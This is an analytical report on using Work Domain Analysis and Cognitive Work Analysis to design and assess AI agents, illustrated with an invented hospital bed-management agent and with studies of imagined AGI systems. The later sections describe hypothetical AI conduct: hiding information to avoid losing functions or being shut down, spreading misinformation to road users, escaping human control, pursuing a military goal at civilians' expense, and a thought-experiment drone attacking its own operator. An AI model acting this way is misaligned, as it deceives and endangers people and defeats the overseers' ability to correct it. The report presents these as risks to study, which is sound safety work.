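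All seven responded to the same event but differed over whether the mission, safety or security mattered most. The model shows where their reasoning diverges and how that affects which plan they choose. A wingman given only the mission's purpose could not have predicted which of these responses its pilot would want.

In the hospital, the frame might be "ordinary night" or "emergency department full". A bed manager might refuse to wake a patient for a transfer on an ordinary night but accept it when people are waiting on trolleys. The agent would need to know which frame the manager had adopted, as well as what the manager values, to judge whether the night transfer was a mistake.

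An agent outage resembles the lost link. When the agent stops responding, one manager may assume that its bookings still stand, while another cancels them all and starts again. If both are on duty, a patient could get two beds or none. The hospital can prevent this by asking both managers beforehand what they would do and agreeing on a procedure.

The model is less useful for describing the agent's own goal, because it describes the manager's intentions. An analyst could draw a second model for the agent, but would need good evidence of what the agent intends. Even the evidence about the experts' intentions is limited, since interviews record what people think they would do. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and the small number of interviews. They also say that their models are static, although intentions can change with new information.

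This may also no longer be WDA, because a model that starts from a frame such as "lost link" describes a situation somebody has already thought of, so it is not event-independent. The researchers could reuse their general model of the mission for both situations they studied, which preserves some of the benefit of event-independence. But the hospital would still need the ordinary hierarchy for a night that fits none of its frames.

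### Which drawing to use

The right choice depends on what the hospital needs to find out:

| What the hospital wants to do | Suitable drawing |
|---|---|
| Describe the job before choosing an agent | The office's hierarchy without the agent |
| Find out which functions an outage would affect | Agent and staff both listed as equipment |
| Supervise the agent, or find the cause of a fault | A separate hierarchy for the agent |
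| Decide how much of the planning to hand over | Nested hierarchies |
| Help the agent anticipate its human colleagues | A model of intent, alongside the office's hierarchy |

Analysts disagree most about whether to use one hierarchy or two. A single hierarchy with shading works well when the automation's role changes, because the analyst only has to change the shading. Separate hierarchies suit automation with a fixed role, especially if operators have to diagnose or repair it. An AI agent may need both, because the hospital can change the agent's role in a minute by giving it another permission, and someone has to find out why it did something odd. It would be reasonable to keep one shaded hierarchy for the office and a separate one for the people who maintain the agent, with the same names for anything that appears in both.

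Others would deal with much of this outside the hierarchy. *Integrated System Design* treats automation as an actor alongside people and proposes identifying the work demands it can handle, whatever the situation. This fits the strict reading of Vicente, because the hierarchy describes the work and later phases of CWA cover who or what does it. This works well for a hospital that has time for a full analysis. But many projects stop after the first phase, and a hospital that stopped there would have a model of its bed-management office that leaves out the agent.

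The evidence does not yet favour any of these drawings. Mazaeva and Bisantz, Amelink, and Lintern and Zhang each showed that their approach could represent a particular system and reveal something useful about it, but none showed that a supervisor would notice a problem sooner with one drawing than with another. The choice of drawing also affects the results of any later test on the model. For example, deleting the agent can appear to stop the whole office, remove one of two means or change nothing, depending on whether the analyst included the agent and the staff.

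## How can it help divide work between people and AI agents?

The abstraction hierarchy doesn't show who does what, so dividing work between people and AI agents, which engineers call function allocation, requires the later phases of Cognitive Work Analysis (CWA). Matching patients to beds, one function of the fictional bed-management office, can serve as an example.

The second phase establishes when each function is needed. Analysts often draw a contextual activity template, a grid with functions on one side and situations on the other. The office's situations might be an ordinary night, a full emergency department and a failure of the records system. Matching patients to beds is needed in all three. A decision ladder can then list what anyone doing the matching needs to know, such as which beds are clean and which patients are infectious.

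The third phase covers the ways a task could be done. A person might phone each ward and take the first suitable bed, while software could compare every patient with every bed. The analyst doesn't name candidates to do the work until the fourth phase. On an ordinary night, these include the agent and the bed managers. When the records system fails, the agent has nothing to read, so a manager has to phone the wards.

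### Why a fixed division of work breaks down

The hospital could now write down one division of work for each situation. Naikar and her colleague Ben Elix argue in *Integrated System Design* that this isn't enough. They draw on other researchers' field studies of three kinds of workplace:

- Naval aircraft carriers. On paper, the ships have a rigid chain of command. During complex operations, lower-ranked sailors made critical decisions without asking for approval, and there was no fixed match between people and roles.
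- A large American fire department. The first captain to arrive takes command and fills other positions only as the emergency requires. Decisions can pass to a junior firefighter who knows more about the problem, although everyone's formal authority stays the same.
- Surgical teams. The team agrees only a general division of work before an operation. An anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse if another nurse is busy, and a senior doctor may take over a step that has become too difficult for a colleague.

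People in these workplaces often changed who did what because of events nobody had planned for. Designers can't prepare for such events by dividing the work separately for each familiar situation. Vicente, for example, showed how a surgeon and an anaesthetist divide the work during an operation and noted that they may divide it differently beforehand, but this doesn't help a designer with a situation nobody has seen.

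The problem gets worse when designers build the division of work into the equipment. If the hospital decides that the agent will track beds, it may not give ward nurses a screen that lists the beds. If the agent then fails while the bed managers are busy, a nurse who has time to help can't see which beds are free.

The field studies are good evidence that human teams reorganise themselves, but weaker evidence about teams that include AI. An anaesthetist who steps in for a nurse has watched nurses work for years, but a nurse may know much less about what an agent can take over from her, or what it was doing when it stopped.

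### Recording who could do what

Naikar and Elix propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities. It shows all the work that each person or machine could take on, whatever the situation. The analyst applies six criteria to each piece of work and rules out anyone who could never do it. The examples here come from their study of a future maritime surveillance aircraft:

| Criterion | Effect on the aircraft's crew |
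|---|---|
| Compliance with rules | Only the flying crew can arm weapons, because this needs the captain's authority |
| Safety and reliability | Two people must be responsible for piloting, though one could manage it |
| Access to information and controls | Only people at windows can sight targets by eye |
| Coordination | Favours giving every sensor to one person |
| Competencies | Favours several sensor operators, because one person would have too much to learn |
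| Workload | Also favours several sensor operators |

Coordination and workload rarely set limits that always hold, because a crew may accept a heavy workload for an hour in an emergency. Most such limits come from the other four criteria.

An invented version for the hospital might look like this:

| Work | Bed manager | Ward nurse | Porter | AI agent | Reason for ruling others out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
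| Tracking beds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Porters can't open the records |
| Matching patients to beds | Yes | No | No | Yes | Nurses and porters lack the training |
| Approving a night move | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hospital rules require a manager or nurse |
| Moving the patient | No | Yes | Yes | No | Managers lack the training, and the agent has no body |

"Yes" means that someone can do the work, not that they will. The people on duty decide that at the time.

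Even this small diagram allows many arrangements. If two candidates could do a piece of work, it can be staffed in three ways, by either one alone or by both. In general, *n* candidates give 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ways, the number of groups with at least one member. Tracking beds has three candidates and therefore seven ways. The other three rows have two candidates and three ways each. If the choices are independent, the hospital has 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 189 possible arrangements. Naikar and Elix's rough count for the surveillance aircraft was about 10<sup>27</sup>.

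No designer could examine all 189 arrangements, but *Integrated System Design* explains why nobody has to. Each person's displays and training only need to support the work in that person's column, so the hospital can design for four columns instead. The same applies to the agent, which needs a way to hand over or pick up any work in its column.

A system that allows more arrangements isn't necessarily better. If the hospital let the agent approve night moves, the count would rise from 189 to 441, but in some of the new arrangements the agent would approve its own proposals. The count also includes arrangements that would work badly, such as one nurse doing everything she is allowed to do.

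Naikar and Elix acknowledge that they had demonstrated the approach only as a concept, and that its viability was "not fully established".

### A worked case with a human crew

A later project used the diagram to develop a design. In *Designing for Adaptation in Workers’ Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures*, Elix and Naikar studied the crew of the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft, who would also have to operate an uncrewed aircraft released from it. They started with an abstraction hierarchy that included piloting as a function. They then drew a contextual activity template covering situations from the hangar to the search area and back, and a decision ladder for flying and navigating.

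Applying the six criteria produced a list of candidates. Any of the six people at workstations in the cabin could pilot the uncrewed aircraft. The two on the flight deck could use its sensor to find targets. The two at the observer stations could take part only if the air force gave them suitable displays.

There was still a choice between the most obvious design, in which the whole crew operated the uncrewed aircraft, and the most obvious alternative, in which only one or two people did. Elix and Naikar compared the crew roles against the same six criteria. The senior tactical commander knew how to use an aircraft tactically, but might lose sight of the wider mission while concentrating on the uncrewed aircraft. The operators of radar and similar sensors had the lightest workload, but they were the least experienced members of the crew.

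Elix and Naikar therefore considered training and career progression together with the crew's roles. They cite research on naval navigation teams, in which sailors at different stages of their careers have overlapping skills, so the team can train while doing its job. A hospital could similarly have new bed managers match patients to beds by hand before they supervise the agent.

The air force accepted the design for further development, and the project kept to its schedule and budget. This supports the claim that an analyst can get from a hierarchy to a practical crew design. As with the early warning aircraft, though, acceptance isn't evidence of better performance. The design also divided work only among people, not between people and AI agents.

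### Beyond one person and one machine

Naikar and her co-authors extend the argument to AI in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023). They object to two standard tools for function allocation. One is a list, first drawn up in 1951, of what people and machines each do better. The other is a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. At the middle levels, the machine suggests an action and a person approves or vetoes it.

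One objection is that ability depends on circumstances. In a study of military transport planning, the machine's schedules were usually out of date because conditions or the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of schedules than they might have alone.

A second objection is that people can't usefully approve or veto a decision they can't judge. Chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake, at least in the time available. But the higher levels of the scale, where the machine acts alone, are risky because AI can fail or make things up. This risk will shrink as agents become more reliable.

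The third objection, which better agents would not remove, is that both tools lead designers to think about one person, one machine and one task. The hospital might decide that its agent suggests transfers and a bed manager approves them. That decision leaves out the nurse who has to prepare the patient, the porter who is busy elsewhere, and a second agent that schedules the cleaners.

To describe work in larger groups, Naikar and her co-authors combine three bodies of theory:

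- Distributed cognition treats thinking as something that people and their tools do together. Edwin Hutchins, who developed the theory, studied navigation on a US Navy ship, where ten people took part and none of them determined the ship's progress alone. A designer should therefore analyse the whole network and its surroundings.
- The joint cognitive systems approach treats people and machines as a single unit. It asks what the unit achieves and whether it can stay in control when something unexpected happens.
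- Self-organisation means that a new pattern of work emerges as individuals adjust to events and to one another, without a central planner. A designer should set firm limits and leave room for new patterns within them.

If people and machines are a single unit, it makes little sense to ask which of them should do a task. Naikar and her co-authors notice this difficulty, but think that anyone designing such a unit must eventually consider how its members share the work.

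They propose using CWA to bring the three together. The first three phases do not distinguish between people and machines. In the fourth, the analyst uses the diagram to identify who or what could do each piece of work. They rename the fifth phase "actor competencies analysis" to cover the abilities machines need as well as those people need. The designer then supports the overlaps between people and machines instead of assigning each function to one side.

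One example is an imaginary ambulance service. A machine sends the closest ambulance with a suitably trained crew to a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that another ambulance, with only first-aid staff, is nearer and sends that one too. In another emergency, the machine plans a route, and a dispatcher hears about a blocked road and suggests a detour. The driver cuts across a golf course instead, and the machine plans a new route from there.

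The example shows how people and AI might find a route together without anyone dividing up the task beforehand. But it's easy to invent cases in which improvising helps. Sending two ambulances to one patient could leave no ambulance near the next emergency, and the example doesn't show how often that would happen.

The 2023 proposal rests on argument and on evidence from human crews and earlier kinds of automation. Naikar and her co-authors say that nobody had yet demonstrated the use of CWA to design self-organising systems of people and AI. They also worry about the effort of analysing a whole organisation. From experience, they suspect that a less detailed analysis might work nearly as well, and they suggest treating a whole team as one actor where this makes sense.

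### Pressures from outside the workplace

A division of work that suits the staff may still be illegal, or unacceptable to the public. The Sociotechnical Influences Space, which Australian defence researchers published in 2021, is a diagram for finding such problems early. It arranges influences into six levels: societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human and technological. Arrows show how these influences affect one another and the outcomes of safety, productivity, health and acceptability. The researchers adapted it from a model in which Rasmussen traced the causes of accidents through every level from government down to the hazardous work.

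They tried it on an imagined future in which the Royal Australian Air Force uses AI agents on a large scale alongside people. They took the influences from published research. One of their searches found 725 review articles, of which 51 seemed relevant enough to analyse further. Some arrows rest on observations, some on reasoning and some only on hypotheses.

The trial produced several considerations that an analysis of the workplace alone could miss. A new law on legal responsibility could rule out a use of AI after years of investment in making it reliable. The air force might also choose not to use an agent on every operation, so that people keep their skills. Because people get a sense of dignity from their work, there may also be a moral reason to leave them some tasks that a machine could do.

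The researchers compared their diagram with two Australian government studies of AI ethics and judged that it gave more attention to matters such as human dignity, employment policy and empathy. This is weak evidence that the diagram is better, since they made the comparison themselves and the other studies had different aims. The researchers concluded that the trial showed the tool could be applied to a complex organisation but did not establish its value for design.

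The diagram could still help an analyst fill in the table of who can do what. If the public would not accept software moving sleeping patients without a person's agreement, the hospital may need a rule about it. That rule then appears in the table as a limit on the agent.

### Newer research on human-AI teams

*Human-Centered AI-Paired Work Systems* (Hölzle and Haner, 2025) also treats AI as an actor whose share of the work can change from one stage to the next. Hölzle and Haner suggest that the smallest unit worth analysing is a person with two agents, one that assists the person and one that works on the task. The two agents may give conflicting advice. For example, a bed manager's assistant might recommend letting a patient sleep when the office's agent recommends a transfer, so the hospital would need a procedure for resolving such conflicts. Hölzle and Haner support their model by argument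 and do not use WDA or CWA.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* stays closer to the older approach. It recommends giving AI the tasks that need speed and precision and leaving people the decisions that need judgement and ethics. It adds that a person's functions must together form "a psychologically sensible role". This would be a useful check on the hospital's table, which lists what a bed manager could do but doesn't show whether the work the agent usually leaves her makes a reasonable job.

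Experiments give some reason for caution about mixed teams. *When robots reshape teams*, a study of search and rescue, reports that researchers have consistently found teams with autonomous agents less efficient than all-human teams in processing information, tracking the situation and overall performance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review, notes that an AI teammate changes how people coordinate and does not automatically improve results. It also reports that well-timed advice about teamwork, such as how to allocate resources, can help. These results depend on the agents tested, and better agents may do better. Still, they are a reason not to assume that adding another candidate to a row of the table always makes a team more adaptable.

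### Who answers for the work

Naikar and Elix use "can be responsible" to mean that a person or machine can do a piece of work. A hospital also needs somebody to answer for the result. *Integrated System Design* accepts the view that only people can own a problem, so people choose how the work is arranged even when a machine does it. The paper does not specify which person is answerable when work passes from one person or machine to another.

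*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* warns that using AI in group decisions can spread responsibility so widely that nobody clearly holds it, and calls for clear lines of authority. The hospital's table could have this effect because it allows either a bed manager or a nurse to approve a night move. If the agent proposes one, the manager may assume that the nurse, who is with the patient, will object if there is a problem, while the nurse may assume that the manager has already checked. Then nobody does the work of checking, a possibility that the formula 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 leaves out.

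One solution is to let different workers take on a task while keeping the authority over it fixed. On the surveillance aircraft, several people can help with navigation, but only the flying crew can arm weapons. In the fire department, a junior expert could make a decision without changing anyone's formal authority. The hospital could similarly make one bed manager on each shift responsible for every transfer, whoever arranges it, and have the agent record who approved each one.

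These precedents come from human teams, and an agent may make the manager's position harder. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reviews research showing that people who supervise automation tend to have trouble noticing when it goes wrong and working out why. If the manager learns about the night's transfers from a list in the morning, it is too late for her to prevent a bad one. The hospital would have to show her each proposal in time to stop it, and limit how many the agent can make at once.

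## What did the method find when applied to a future combat aircraft run by AGI?

The hospital's staff can take back the work whenever they distrust the agent. Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, and seven co-authors chose a case where people might not be able to. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft system run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) and used WDA to work out how it could cause harm.

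Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of the system's other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, added a second risk method and sorted the results into five categories.

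This is the most direct use of WDA on advanced AI. But many people had reached similar conclusions about AGI without drawing a hierarchy, so it is unclear how much the method contributed.

### How the researchers imagined the system

Salmon calls the aircraft system The Executor. The same project, funded by the Australian Research Council, also includes MILTON, an imagined AGI that manages road traffic in one Australian state.

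The traffic study, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), explains what the team means by AGI. It calls present AI "narrow" because it can do only one or a few specific tasks. An AGI would perform many cognitive tasks as people do, and arguably better. It would learn, reason, use language and pursue complex goals in uncertain conditions. The researchers also expect an AGI to keep improving itself by applying what it learns, and this expectation affects which risks they find.

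The aircraft papers had eight authors, four of whom worked at the University of the Sunshine Coast. The others worked at WorkSafe Victoria, a workplace safety regulator, and at the universities of Melbourne, Birmingham and Southampton. Several had experience in defence research, but none listed an air force or an AI company as an employer.

Apparently the same eight people carried out the traffic study, which describes its procedure in detail. They imagined a government-owned system that would begin operating around 2050. It would control driverless cars, road signs and surveillance, while a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitored it. In an online workshop, the researchers discussed which of the road system's current functions an AGI could take over. In two more workshops, they built an abstraction hierarchy, starting with the goals of safety, efficiency, a cleaner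 environment and a sound economy. They then asked what people, machines and infrastructure the system would need, and considered privacy, fairness and public trust. They drew on an existing model of how Australia controls its road system and on their own experience in road safety research.

Six of the researchers used this hierarchy to draw further diagrams over two days, and the other two reviewed them. Nobody outside the team checked the diagrams or the risks. The researchers acknowledge this and say no experts were available because nobody was building such a system. That is true of MILTON as a whole, but there were experts on parts of it. A traffic controller could have said whether the list of tasks was complete, and an AI developer could have commented on how the AGI might behave.

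The aircraft analysis was separate, so its workshops and reviews may have differed. But the same envisioned world problem applied, and outsiders can check even less of a military system.

### Breaking the nodes

The method in the 2022 paper is called Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). A node is any entry in an abstraction hierarchy. The analyst works through them like this:

1. Choose a node.
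2. State how it could go wrong. It might be missing, work badly, or be something the system pursues too far or in the wrong way.
3. Follow the means-ends links upward to see which functions, values and purposes suffer.
4. Record the node, the failure and the consequence as a risk, then go on to the next node.

A small invented hierarchy for a combat aircraft shows what this can find. These entries are not from The Executor.

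| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Protect ground forces, obey the law of war |
| Values and priority measures | Minimise threats to ground forces, minimise harm to civilians, minimise loss of aircraft |
| Purpose-related functions | Finding targets, deciding whether to attack, reporting to commanders |
| Object-related processes | Sensing, comparing plans, carrying messages |
| Physical objects | AGI, aircraft, sensors, radio link, commanders |

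If the radio link fails, it can't carry the messages the AGI uses to report to the commanders. The commanders then can't cancel an attack that endangers civilians, so the system may break the law of war. The analyst records this as a risk. It is an ordinary engineering failure that the deletion test used on the kitchen model would also reveal.

If the AGI pursues the value "minimise threats to ground forces" too far, it attacks anything that might be a threat. The purpose above this value is to protect ground forces, which the AGI is doing very well, so an analyst who only follows links upward will find nothing wrong. To find the harm, the analyst has to go down to the function "deciding whether to attack" and then up a different link to "minimise harm to civilians". Both values depend on this function, and the AGI is using it to serve the first in a way that harms the second.

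In 2022, Salmon and colleagues judged this kind of risk among the most critical. A hierarchy can help an analyst find such risks because it puts all the values on one level, where they can be compared in pairs. With *v* values, there are *v* × (*v* − 1) ways for the system to pursue one at the expense of another. The invented aircraft has three values and therefore six possibilities, such as saving aircraft at the expense of ground forces. The football department that McLean and colleagues modelled had 25 values, which would give 600. Listing the possibilities is easy, but somebody has to judge which are credible, and the hierarchy doesn't help much with that.

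### Breaking the links

The second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL), looks for communication failures. It assumes that organisations and their technology fail mainly because information does not reach the people, machines or tasks that need it.

The analyst first draws three networks. The first shows the tasks and how they depend on one another, the second shows the people, machines and organisations that communicate, and the third shows the information they use. The analyst then combines them to show which information should pass along each link. Finally, the analyst breaks the links one at a time and asks what could happen if each piece of information failed to arrive.

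In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, for example, "traffic status" should pass from the task of monitoring the roads to the task of operating them, and from MILTON to people driving partly automated cars, who need it to choose a route. One researcher worked through the broken links, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team then revised them. The team found 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between actors. Many risks belonged to more than one category, so the columns in this table add up to more than those totals.

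| What the risk concerns | Links between tasks | Links between actors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| AGI leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| AGI preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these risks are unremarkable. For example, if nobody passes on crash data, MILTON can't learn what makes a road dangerous. Only about 6% concern an AGI that leaves human control. But the counts don't measure danger, because they depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the information. The 141 task risks amount to about nine for each of the 15 links between MILTON's five main tasks. With a shorter list of information, the researchers would have found fewer risks in the same system.

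The reported number of links between actors is also puzzling. The researchers say their network includes only the links between MILTON and each of the other actors. With 33 actors, that allows at most 64 one-way links, but they report 546. They conclude from the 546 links that the actors are unusually well connected, and that conclusion needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### What each method can miss

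Breaking a link can reveal a problem even when every node works. In the hypothetical aircraft, the AGI might report to commanders over a working radio but leave out its reason for choosing a target, so the commanders approve an attack they would otherwise have stopped. An analyst who breaks nodes might think of this when considering how reporting could go wrong, but one who breaks links will reach it by working through the list of information, provided the list includes the reason for an attack.

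A risk can also arise when every message arrives complete and on time but the messages describe an attack that no commander would want. EAST-BL has no obvious place for this risk because no link has broken. An analyst breaking nodes would find it by asking how the AGI could pursue its values wrongly. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* acknowledges a similar limit. Its researchers considered information that did not arrive, but not how information travelled, so they left out cyber attacks and the dangers of connecting MILTON to the internet.

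The 2024 abstract presents its five categories as the joint result of both methods, so it is hard to tell what each contributed to the aircraft study. WDA-BN alone had already identified the two most critical kinds of risk in 2022.

*Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), which came between the two papers, applied three methods to the aircraft and again found the same two kinds of risk most critical. This agreement is less reassuring than usual because the same eight people used all three methods on a system they had imagined themselves. Each method makes up for the weaknesses of the others, but any belief about AGI that all eight shared could have affected all three analyses.

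### The five categories of risk

Salmon and colleagues list these categories in the 2024 paper:

- Sub-optimal performance: the AGI does its job badly.
- Goal alignment: it pursues its goals at the expense of other things that people value.
- Super-intelligence: it becomes too capable for people to manage.
- Over-control: the name suggests an AGI that takes over decisions people ought to make.
- Enfeeblement: the name suggests people who come to depend on the AGI and lose the ability to do without it.

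The researchers think defence organisations' existing design processes can deal with most of the performance risks, but that the other four categories of risk need new controls. They also say that safety management systems have never had to deal with two of the categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence.

This seems too strong for goal alignment. Safety managers have long dealt with people who pursue one target at the expense of another, though some of the usual remedies may not work with an AGI. In the intensive care units that Krupp and colleagues studied, a manager could find out about such a conflict by asking the nurses. An AGI's answer might not be true, and it may act on thousands of decisions before anyone asks.

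Super-intelligence is more plausibly new. Supervisors have not had to control something that can out-think everyone in the organisation, although they often know less than the specialists they supervise.

Over-control and enfeeblement are closer to known problems with automation. Air traffic controllers, pilots and plant operators can lose practice when a machine does most of the work. An AGI could make this worse because it might take over planning and judgement as well as routine control.

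### Which risks came from the model?

Using the invented aircraft, we can separate what a hierarchy supplies from what an analyst has to add:

| Category | What the hierarchy supplies | What the analyst has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The things that can fail, and what depends on them | How each one might fail |
| Goal alignment | The values that could conflict | A reason to think the AGI would favour one of them |
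| Super-intelligence | The functions that people could no longer manage | The assumption that the AGI becomes far more capable |
| Over-control | The functions the AGI could take over | A reason to think it would do so, or that people would let it |
| Enfeeblement | The functions that need human skill | The loss of that skill over time |

The performance risks follow most directly from the hierarchy, because an analyst can find them by removing entries and tracing the effects. The goal alignment risks follow only partly, because the hierarchy shows that the AGI could protect ground forces at the expense of civilians but gives no reason to think it would.

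The risk of super-intelligence hardly follows from the hierarchy, because none of the links in a hierarchy represents a resource becoming more intelligent. The analyst has to introduce that change and then use the hierarchy to trace its consequences. The team's description of AGI already includes self-improvement, so it isn't surprising that the analysis produced this risk.

The researchers were also worried about AGI before they modelled the aircraft. *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Salmon, Hancock and Carden, 2019) called for immediate action. *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021) opens with a warning that AGI "could either revolutionize or destroy humanity", and the 2022 aircraft paper opens with almost the same sentence. By 2021 the team had also reviewed other people's work on AGI risk, which already described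 AGIs that escape human control, develop unsafe goals or lack adequate values.

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* provides more direct evidence. While the researchers were still imagining MILTON, they discussed and noted its possible consequences, and these notes informed the risk assessment. Some of the risks may therefore have been written down before anyone broke a link.

The motives that study attributes to MILTON also came from outside the model. A broken link can show that MILTON's human controllers do not receive its plans, but the researchers further suggest that MILTON might withhold information that makes it look bad, to avoid losing functions or autonomy. They support this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire certain secondary goals, such as avoiding being switched off. That argument may be right, but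 breaking a link does not test it. The researchers also predict that MILTON might recommend abolishing the road system because it kills and injures so many people.

People can reach the same conclusions without WDA. In 2023 a report from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference described a simulated drone whose task was to destroy missile sites. A human operator had the final say, and the drone attacked the operator for getting in its way. People at first took this for a real test, but Willison (2023) notes that it was a thought experiment. Its inventor produced a clear example of a goal alignment risk just by imagining a goal and an obstacle.

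The less dramatic findings are better evidence that modelling is useful. The traffic researchers had not expected public relations to matter so much, and they say earlier work on AGI risk had missed this. They noticed it when they listed MILTON's daily tasks and saw that all the others affected how the public regarded MILTON. If people came to distrust MILTON, the government might remove it even if it was making the roads safer.

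The researchers also noticed that MILTON would have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and would have to reach them through phone apps, the media and social media. They inferred that it might use misinformation to influence road users. The diagram shows the dependence on apps and media, which a city could plan for now, but the inference about misinformation also requires an assumption about MILTON's goals.

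### The controls they propose

Salmon and colleagues call for three groups of controls: on the people and companies that develop AGI, within the AGI itself, and in the wider sociotechnical system. The team may have chosen these groups before it had results. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes the project's aim as designing and testing controls "in each category". If so, the aircraft study shows that the risks it identified can be sorted into the three groups, but not that these are the best groups to use.

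The traffic study gives examples that would fit each group. Developers could make sure the training data are complete and varied. Within the AGI, they could set minimum and maximum priorities for its goals, so that it cannot ignore one or pursue another without limit. In the wider system, human controllers could have access to MILTON's data, simulations and plans, and see what it is aware of as well as what it is doing.

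A hierarchy helps with the second of these because it already lists the values that need limits. For the invented aircraft, designers could require the AGI to call off any attack above a certain risk to civilians, however much the attack would help ground forces. The hierarchy would not specify that level of risk.

Giving controllers access to the AGI's plans would help with ordinary misunderstandings. It is less reassuring against a super-intelligent AGI, because controllers would have to understand the plans and know that the AGI was following the ones it showed them. In that case, the controls on developers and in the wider system matter more because they depend less on the AGI's cooperation.

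Later work by members of the group pays more attention to the wider system. Salmon, in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, argues that every interaction in a system needs safety controls, including those between different AI agents. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, consider the roles people might need to take on when AI arrives. For example, highway engineers might need someone to work with the AI, confirm its schedule and then coordinate with everyone else. This study is more modest than one about AGI in combat, but an organisation could act on it straight away.

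### What aircraft and agents could do by late 2026

The imagined aircraft seemed closer to reality in late 2026 than in 2022. In May 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that an AI system had flown an experimental F-16 against a human pilot while Frank Kendall, then head of the US Air Force, sat in the front seat. In spring 2025, *AI-controlled fighter jets are closer than we think* (TechCentral, 2025) quoted an American rear admiral who thought the navy's next combat jet could be its last with a pilot in the cockpit.

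By then, manufacturers were building uncrewed combat jets. The OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Autonomous Combat Drones Raises Future Risks* (2025) describes General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Gambit aircraft, which fly with varying degrees of autonomy. In July 2026 BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, an aircraft meant for electronic warfare and precision strikes. The OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* calls it the UK's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft. The OECD classes both developments as hazards because they could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so.

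None of these aircraft is The Executor. An AI system that can win a dogfight may be unable to do anything else, which makes it narrow by the team's definition. General-purpose agents come closer to the team's definition of AGI because they already write software, do research and plan long projects in many fields. The researchers placed MILTON around 2050 because they used forecasts that put AGI between 2040 and 2070. By February 2026, Zweibelson (2026) was telling military readers in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* to expect AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade or less.

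Some developers have begun to combine general models with weapons. TechSpot describes a demonstration in California by Scout AI. Someone entered a command, and a large AI model planned the mission and divided it among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models sent their own instructions to the software that drove and flew the machines. The system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

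An analyst could draw the tasks, actors and messages in that demonstration without imagining any of them. The analyst could then ask, for example, whether a drone would carry on with the attack, wait or return if its link to the large model were broken. Salmon and his co-authors could only discuss such questions among themselves, but Scout AI could cut the link on a test range and see what the drone does.

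## What can the hierarchy not show about an agent with open-ended capabilities?

Scout AI can test the effect of cutting a link only if someone has listed it, and an agent with open-ended capabilities can make unlisted links.

### The list of processes

Suppose the hospital's bed-management agent can read records, message wards and book transfers. The hospital then gives it three more tools, which let it change the cleaning rota, search the web, and write and run its own programs. The analyst adds an object-related process to the hierarchy for each new tool.

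The agent can use any one or more of these six tools for a task, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> − 1 = 63 possible sets. Order also matters, since booking a transfer before reading the patient's record is different from booking it afterwards. If the agent uses each tool at most once, there are 6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956 possible sequences, and there is no limit if it can repeat tools.

WDA leaves combinations out on purpose, so the 63 possible sets of the agent's six tools don't count against the hierarchy. Six kitchen utensils also form 63 sets. The agent's ability to write programs does create a problem. Suppose the agent writes one that reads the records and estimates which patients will go home tomorrow, then keeps it for later use. "Forecasting discharges" is now a process the agent can carry out, but nobody drew it in the hierarchy. The agent also has seven tools and 127 possible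 sets, and each further tool will roughly double the number of sets.

If the analyst treated "running programs", which is already on the drawing, as covering the forecast, the deletion test would stop working. The analyst would have to link that entry to all four of the office's functions, because a program might help with any of them. If the records system failed, every function would still appear to have a means, because the agent could in theory write a program for it, even though the program would have no records to read.

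How much of the drawing has to change depends on what the agent does with its forecast. The agent could use it to plan tomorrow's beds, but it could also message doctors and urge them to discharge the patients it expects to leave soon.

| Level | Planning tomorrow's beds | Urging doctors to discharge patients |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | No change | No change |
| Values and priority measures | No change | Add "minimise unsafe discharges" |
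| Purpose-related functions | No change | Add "influencing discharges" |
| Object-related processes | Add "forecasting discharges" | Add "forecasting discharges" and "persuading doctors" |
| Physical objects | Add the program | Add the program |

The main defence of WDA is that purposes, values and physical limits stay the same no matter who acts. The hospital has the same number of beds whether a manager or an agent fills them, a porter can't be in two places at once, and privacy law still applies. This defence works for the cases in the left-hand column, where the agent has found a new means to an old function and the analyst only has to update the bottom two levels.

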